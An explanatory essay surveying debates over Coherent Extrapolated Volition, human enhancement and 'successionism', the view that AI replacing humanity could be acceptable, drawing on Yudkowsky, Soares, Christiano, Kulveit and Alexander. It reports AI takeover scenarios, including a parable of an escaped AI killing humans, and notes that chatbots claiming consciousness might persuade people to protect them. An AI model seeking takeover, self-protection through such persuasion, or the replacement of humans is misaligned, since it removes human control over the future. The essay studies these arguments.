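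The AI begins with the humans who exist now. It works out what they would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. For example, a man reaching for a poisoned cup wants the drink, but wouldn't if he knew about the poison. A smoker wants a cigarette, but might not if she could change her own cravings.

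The AI then compares the results and acts only to the extent that most of these idealised people would want the same thing. For example, nearly all of them might want not to become paperclips. If Carlsmith is right to doubt that human values converge, an AI following CEV might do little.

Someone who welcomes minds of every kind can consistently want an AI to consult only humans, because humans' wishes can be for the good of others. Under CEV, if people would care about animals, aliens or artificial minds after enough reflection, the AI would look after them too. Consulting all possible minds would mean consulting paperclip maximisers, and if "Value is Fragile" is right, most possible minds don't care about anyone else's welfare.

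In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky gives another reason to consult everyone alive. He thinks no one should decide humanity's destiny on their own authority, or give others cause to think somebody else would create a better future. Consulting everyone is a way to avoid both.

An obvious objection is that this is unfair to animals and to any future posthumans or AIs, because they matter only if present humans would care about them. Yudkowsky could reply that this objection is a human moral judgement, and that if it is sound, wiser humans would act on it. The strength of that reply depends on how much reason we have to trust human reflection.

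CEV could in principle allow the end of Homo sapiens, because nothing in its definition protects the species. If 70% of people, once idealised, wanted to become something else and 30% wanted to stay human, both groups might still agree that everyone should choose for themselves. The species would then last as long as some people chose to stay human and raised children who did the same.

Suppose instead that nearly everyone, on reflection, came to agree with the view Yudkowsky expressed on Bankless that it is wrong to have unenhanced children when one could have better ones. CEV could then favour ending such births, which would end the species. The few who disagreed would be left alone only if the others wanted that. CEV could also favour a mass killing, but only if most people, at their wisest, would want one, which is much harder to imagine.

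The consent in all these cases is hypothetical. It is what people would agree to if they knew and understood far more, and the actual people might be horrified by it. *time to think about asi constitutions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that there is "no guarantee" that we would now endorse the values CEV arrives at. The procedure itself could also change. In June 2004, Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list that humanity's collective volition might choose to change how it worked, or to write some other kind of program altogether.

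On Arbital, he recommends CEV only to people who are "extremely confident" that they can align a very advanced AI on complicated targets. He thinks nobody is close to that, so by his own standard CEV would be a reckless goal for a first superintelligence.

### What MIRI asks for now

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a 2023 essay for Time, Yudkowsky still thought that humanity could, in principle, survive creating something much smarter than itself, but he wrote that this would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights. He and Soares call for a halt, which they want to use to find a safer way forward.

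They currently think the most promising option is to make some humans smarter. They argue in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on their book's website, that people can solve alignment in principle, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that merely sounds clever, much as alchemists kept believing they were about to make gold. People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were fooling themselves. These people would also start with ordinary human motives, unlike an AI.

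This proposal departs from "Growing Up is Hard", where Yudkowsky was annoyed by people who asked why we don't just augment humans instead of building AI, because he expected augmentation to be a race against madness. The new proposal is more modest, since the enhanced researchers would not have to turn themselves into superintelligences. They might still need decades, so the halt has to come first.

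Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know whether human enhancement would work, and that the enhanced people might try to seize power. To reduce that danger, they would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. They also say that people who reject human enhancement can still join them in shutting down AI development.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a limited number of researchers changing to solve a particular problem, though Torres might see this as the first stage of replacing the species. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect enhancement to let humanity compete with machines. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* they compare enhanced humans facing a superintelligence to cyborg horses, built with 1908 technology, racing a Model T. If people eventually build an ASI, even enhanced humans will depend on its goodwill.

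Their longer-term hopes are close to those of Fun Theory. They write on the If Anyone Builds It website that humanity could steer towards a future in which "humans (or our descendants)" live alongside strange new civilisations. They would find it "outright dystopian" to lock civilisation into twenty-first-century values. MIRI's 2024 footnote about the tragedy of never building ASI is consistent with these hopes.

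The bracketed words are the important ones for Torres's charge. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that people now alive should survive, and they would welcome a future that still has humans in it. But a future with only our descendants would also satisfy them, and they don't say it would be worse.

### What the book leaves out

The printed book covers these hopes in much less detail than its website does. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the website that the wish to see humanity replaced doesn't seem important to their core argument, but is worth answering somewhere, "even if not in the main body of the book". The book mentions human enhancement in Chapter 13, but they leave most of the discussion for the website.

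Konstantinou, who rejects transhumanism but takes the danger from AI seriously, concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares "downplay their transhumanist commitments in the book" to build a broad coalition against frontier AI. He cites Torres's review, so his verdict is not fully independent, but it matches what Yudkowsky and Soares say about their choice of material.

Torres's complaint that the title hides a time limit is weaker, because the authors state a similar limit in their introduction. They predict that everyone will die if someone builds ASI with "anything remotely like current techniques".

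"Downplay" is therefore a fair description, but "propaganda" that hides the authors' worldview is not. They explain it on their book's website, in answer to a question most readers would never have asked, and Yudkowsky has published his hopes for a posthuman future under his own name since the 1990s.

The omission still matters to readers who think humanity should never build ASI, because they could finish the book and join the campaign without realising that its leaders hope to build one eventually. This makes little difference to whether they should support a halt today, but it would matter a great deal once someone proposed lifting the halt.

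## What do LessWrong writers say to those who would accept AI successors?

Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome successors eventually, provided people first learn to build good ones. Some prominent people in AI are less demanding, and think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Critics on LessWrong call them successionists. Most of these critics also like the idea of strange new minds. They disagree with successionists mainly about what kind of minds AI successors are likely to have, and about who has the right to decide to hand the future over to them.

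### The case for stepping aside

Richard Sutton pioneered reinforcement learning, the technique of training a system by rewarding what it does. In remarks that Yudkowsky and Soares quote on their book's website, he imagines that AIs refuse to cooperate, take over and kill everyone, and then asks, "is it so bad?" He says that humans succeeded earlier species and that it is "kind of arrogant" to think our form should last forever.

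Larry Page expected that humans would merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best won. When Elon Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. According to a Business Insider report quoted by Scott Alexander in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Page used the word at Musk's 2015 birthday celebration, and Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

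Page would leave the choice of successor to competition, whereas Daniel Faggella wants people to aim for a worthy one. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) quotes Faggella's hope for a kind of mind "above man as man is above rodents" and his complaint that "dumb apes forever" would be a bad ending for life on Earth.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a more careful version of the view, on behalf of Sutton and the economist Robin Hanson, in a comment on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). On this view, humans and AIs will probably want different things, and humans would prefer to get their own way. But humans shouldn't sacrifice an enormous amount for it, or keep AIs as slaves forever, because they wouldn't accept such treatment if the positions were reversed. People today also benefit from changes in values that their ancestors would sometimes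 have wanted to prevent. The paperclip maximiser is a misleading example, the argument goes, because real AIs would do something more interesting than make paperclips.

Christiano doesn't share this view, and thinks society should strongly avoid an AI takeover. He wrote the summary because he thought Soares had not engaged with the important parts of his opponents' position.

### Caring about other minds is a human value

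Soares says he wrote his post because people kept asking him why an AI should have our values rather than others. He suspected that most of them asked out of a generosity towards other minds that he shares.

He explains the disagreement with ice cream. He likes vanilla more than chocolate, and he doesn't mind whether an AI agrees. He also wants everyone to have ice cream that they enjoy, and aliens to have whatever satisfies aliens. He thinks an AI must share this broader wish. We can hope that an ant queen gets what she wants, but that doesn't make her hope the same for us.

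The premise, as in "Value is Fragile", is that most possible minds lack this wish. Yudkowsky and Soares later drew a practical conclusion from it, which they call a "cosmic paradox of tolerance". They argue that anyone who wants a diverse future must refuse to give such a mind control, because if it gains control first, it will take the resources that every other kind of mind would have needed. They don't want to exclude such minds forever. A rich civilisation might one day create a few, with guardrails, for the sake of variety.

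Soares illustrates the danger with a parable about AI engineers. One of them doubts that an AI would be "monomaniacal". Another answers that humans would seem monomaniacal to a mind that loved titanium cubes, since we would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy people and never spare one for cubes. The first engineer accepts this but says the AI's values will surely be complex, and complexity is valuable. At that moment the AI escapes, burns every human and every alien it meets for fuel, and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets look vaguely human and no two of them say the same thing, so the shows are complex in a technical sense, but they have no audience. The AI never had feelings, and it took itself apart long ago because watching the shows was not an efficient way to make more of them.

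Another LessWrong writer, who began a series on succession in 2026, criticises the love of complexity by examining what the word could mean. One formal measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A very short program can print a million ones, but a program that prints a million random coin flips has to list nearly all of them. *Hamlet* falls in between because English has many patterns that a program can use to shorten the text. A universe that maximised this measure would therefore consist of noise. Entropy is no better as a measure, since maximising it would disperse everything into gas and minimising it would leave everything frozen and still.

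These arguments count against accepting an AI merely because its values are complicated. They don't show that a real AI would produce puppet shows. "Most possible minds" are also a poor guide to the minds engineers will build, because engineers don't pick minds at random. One commenter on Soares's post suggested that humans may be kind to strangers because they evolved in conditions where helping others benefited the helper, and that training AIs together in similar conditions might make them kind too.

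### Would an AI leave us anything?

Christiano agrees with Soares that AIs won't care about all minds by default. But he objects to the parable's suggestion that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all for their atoms. People care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want, even creatures that can do nothing for them. If an AI cared that much about us, it could leave us a trillionth of the universe's resources and lose almost nothing. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

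Soares doubts that even humans have this kind of concern. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could instead satisfy them in a way that eventually led to the fish "learning the meaning of friendship". Similarly, an AI that was slightly fond of us might remake us into something it liked better. Christiano replies that most people who want to help someone would ask first, and would stop if they learned that the person regarded the help as murder.

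Soares then argues that granting wishes is harder than it sounds. Teenagers often have foolish philosophies, and with enough power some would commit to one permanently. Humans who met very alien minds might do comparable damage by giving them power before wisdom. Another commenter asks why the humans couldn't just leave the aliens alone. That works if we only want the aliens to survive, but it doesn't help them flourish.

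One participant, more radical than Soares, expected that after enough reflection he would probably give minds that happened to be alive in 2022 no special consideration over possible minds that "seem cooler". Christiano didn't believe that humanity would discard 99% of its kindness towards existing beings if it had time to think, and he warned that ordinary people would be sceptical too. Somebody else wrote that they would spend a large part of their resources on ending factory farming, yet could calmly contemplate a future without chickens. An AI might feel the same about us, and so might a human who wished everyone well but didn't mind if the species ended.

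### Why successionism appeals to the people building AI

Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, asks why successionism might spread and mostly sets aside whether it is true. He thinks ideas often catch on because they relieve a conflict between things people already believe. Most people who build advanced AI know the basic argument that it could take control from humans, but they also want to think of themselves as good. They may be sad that machines will surpass human achievements, and they have learned from history that technology usually makes life better. Successionism resolves all of these tensions by presenting the builder as a hero and the loss of humanity as progress.

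Kulveit says that most AI builders find other ways to feel better, such as telling themselves that the good guys should build AI first. He expects successionism to form from ideas already popular, including the fight against prejudice, guilt about the environment and the belief that AIs are our children. AIs may also help spread it, since chatbots that claim to be conscious can persuade people to protect them.

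A commenter objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering them, and pointed out that one could write a very similar essay about why people come to fear AI. Kulveit accepted that he should have used several ideologies as examples, but said that readers get lost without a concrete case. Another reader thought that most successionists never feel the sadness their belief is supposed to relieve. Kulveit offers quotations and a plausible mechanism, but no evidence about what successionists felt before they adopted the belief. Even if he is right about their motives, that doesn't show that their belief is wrong.

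He puts his direct arguments in an appendix. One is about legitimacy. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wants to replace humanity will probably have to use force or trickery. Another is that the decision may be irreversible. We don't understand consciousness or value well, and if we replace ourselves now, we may destroy something before we know it matters.

Kulveit also says that successionists defend the modest claim that some kind of succession may happen one day and could even be desirable. He accuses them of then acting as though they had established a much bolder claim, that the kinds of succession most likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. A person could accept everything Christiano wrote on behalf of Sutton and Hanson about being fair to AIs and still have no reason to think that the first AI able to take over would be good.

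Kulveit accepts that a much wiser humanity might choose to hand over the future after careful thought, and he says this would be very different from losing it in a race. But he argues that going extinct would betray all the generations who struggled to get us here. If we have such a duty to our ancestors, it is hard to see how becoming wiser would release us from it.

### Plastic trees

The writer who attacked complexity in 2026 separates two things that successionists might ask us to give up. "Control successionism" is the view that humans should no longer steer the future. "Experiential successionism" is the view that the universe could be as good as it is now, or better, with only AIs left to experience it. Someone can accept the first without the second, for example by wanting a wise AI to govern a world full of contented humans. The writer doesn't object to incorruptible AIs taking over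 parts of government, but is troubled by the idea that people shouldn't make choices even about their own lives.

The writer illustrates how successionists reason with a story about a man who meets a "Forest Successionist" while walking through a forest. The stranger offers to replace the forest with plastic plants and drones, which would be greener and have more of whatever else the man likes about it. The man answers that he likes real plants for many reasons, including the smell and the bugs. The stranger promises plastic plants with even more of those properties and calls him backward for refusing. The writer suggests that people who can't fully say what they value in a forest should be even more careful about replacing love or happiness with something that matches a description.

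Some readers sided with the stranger. One complained that a plastic forest is obviously worse, and described a forest that would be better, with climbable trees the size of redwoods, some of them bearing peaches, glowing mushrooms, bears that never attack people, and no ticks. He would gladly let it replace many ordinary forests, but not all of them, because variety has value too. That exception weakens the analogy with succession, which would leave no human world to compare with the new one.

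Another commenter rejected the parable's unstated assumption that our distant biological descendants are "us" and AI successors are "them". He feels no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of posthuman AIs, and expects neither to be closer to his present values. He does want to go on living himself, so his indifference about the distant future gives him no reason to accept an AI that kills people now, though it would let him accept the disappearance of Homo sapiens later.

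The writer's own remedy is "territoriality", the view that people may defend their place in the universe without first proving that they deserve it. A critic replied that AI companies could use the same argument to defend their plans, and so could an AI that wanted everything. To rule that out, the writer needs a principle that limits what anyone may take. A ban on aggression might not be enough, because humans could lose their influence gradually without anyone violating their property rights.

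The writer also thinks alignment research can draw people towards succession. People who expect AIs to become vastly more capable than humans, and hope to make them perfectly benevolent, may come to think it ideal for such a being to rule them.

### Which successors would be good enough?

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 2018 post in which Christiano tried to answer this. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than take a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must produce at least 90% of the value an aligned AI would. Christiano guessed that, on average, an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value we lose by failing to align it. He was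 very unsure of this figure and thought further study might move it to zero or above 90%.

He warns against two easy mistakes. The first is to compare AIs to children when one could just as well compare them to corporations, and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies in pursuit of profit. The second is to confuse caring about an AI's welfare with approving of its choices. A conscious AI may deserve kind treatment and still be a terrible ruler of the universe, and companies may soon be able to design AIs that are very good at winning sympathy.

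Christiano nevertheless thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and he defends this with a version of the golden rule. Suppose each civilisation facing a 10% risk of extinction from AI simulated the evolution of another civilisation and handed its world over to the result. They would in effect swap worlds, and none would have to run the risk. To keep out freeloaders, each would hand over only to a civilisation that would have done the same. Christiano calls the scheme "completely insane". He would much prefer an aligned AI, because that would leave people free to change their minds, and he thinks of a good unaligned successor as a backup plan.

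One LessWrong writer, in a 2025 essay, is more willing to take the risk. He borrows the standard Yudkowsky gave Faggella, of conscious beings who care about each other and have fun, and thinks AIs built from language models have a fair chance of meeting it. He thinks there is about an 80% chance they would be conscious. He estimates that if a species of such AIs killed us and settled the universe, the future would still have 70% of its possible value.

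He then compares two gambles. If humanity pauses AI for 30 years, he supposes a 15% chance of a nuclear war that permanently ends industrial civilisation, an expected loss of about 15% of the future's value. If it goes ahead, he supposes a 10% chance that the successors take over. Since a future under them would lack 30% of the value, the expected loss is only 3%, so he would go ahead. He would choose the pause if the AI were a paperclip maximiser, but his own figures don't support that, since a 10% chance of losing everything is still an expected loss of less than 15%.

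The result depends heavily on the 10%. Even if successors are worth 70%, pausing is better once the chance of a takeover exceeds 50%, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it is far higher. The calculation also gives very little weight to the people alive today, because nearly all of them die if either gamble goes badly.

Alexander, a long-standing rationalist writer, sets conditions instead of estimating a percentage. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he writes that he wants successors to be conscious and curious, and that he would be more willing to accept them if they were clearly separate individuals. He doesn't think merging with AI will spare us the choice. Humans have never merged with their cars or laptops, and in chess, teams of humans and computers beat computers alone for only about ten years before the humans stopped adding anything.

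Alexander also asks what we should do if an alien fleet came to kill us and take the Earth. He thinks that even Page would want humanity to fight back, though the aliens might be conscious and far more advanced. He also thinks nobody would call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out their people. For Alexander, the rights to life, liberty and property are enough to justify fighting back. He would be most willing to accept successors who didn't replace us by force. In the optimistic future he describes, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy while humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer robots to human partners. He could see a future close to that as "basically fine".

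### People who reject any replacement

Alexander, Christiano, Soares and Kulveit all object to bad or premature successors but leave room for good ones. Some commenters object even to good ones. One replied to Soares that he really was a "human-centric carbon chauvinist", and asked why his selfish desires should matter less than his generous ones. Another thought Kulveit had conceded too much by allowing that a wiser humanity might hand over the future. This commenter guessed that most people would not want their biological descendants to dwindle to nothing while AIs prospered, even if human intelligence had reached its absolute limit. Better alignment would not answer that objection, which applies equally to a kind, conscious and fascinating successor.

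Posts and comments show which opinions people on LessWrong hold, but not how many people hold each one. The closest thing to a count is a Twitter poll mentioned in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* concludes from the answers that the image of the paperclip maximiser probably explains much of why many effective altruists expect unaligned AIs to create little of value. The poll concerned effective altruism, a neighbouring movement, and it reached whoever happened to see it on Twitter.
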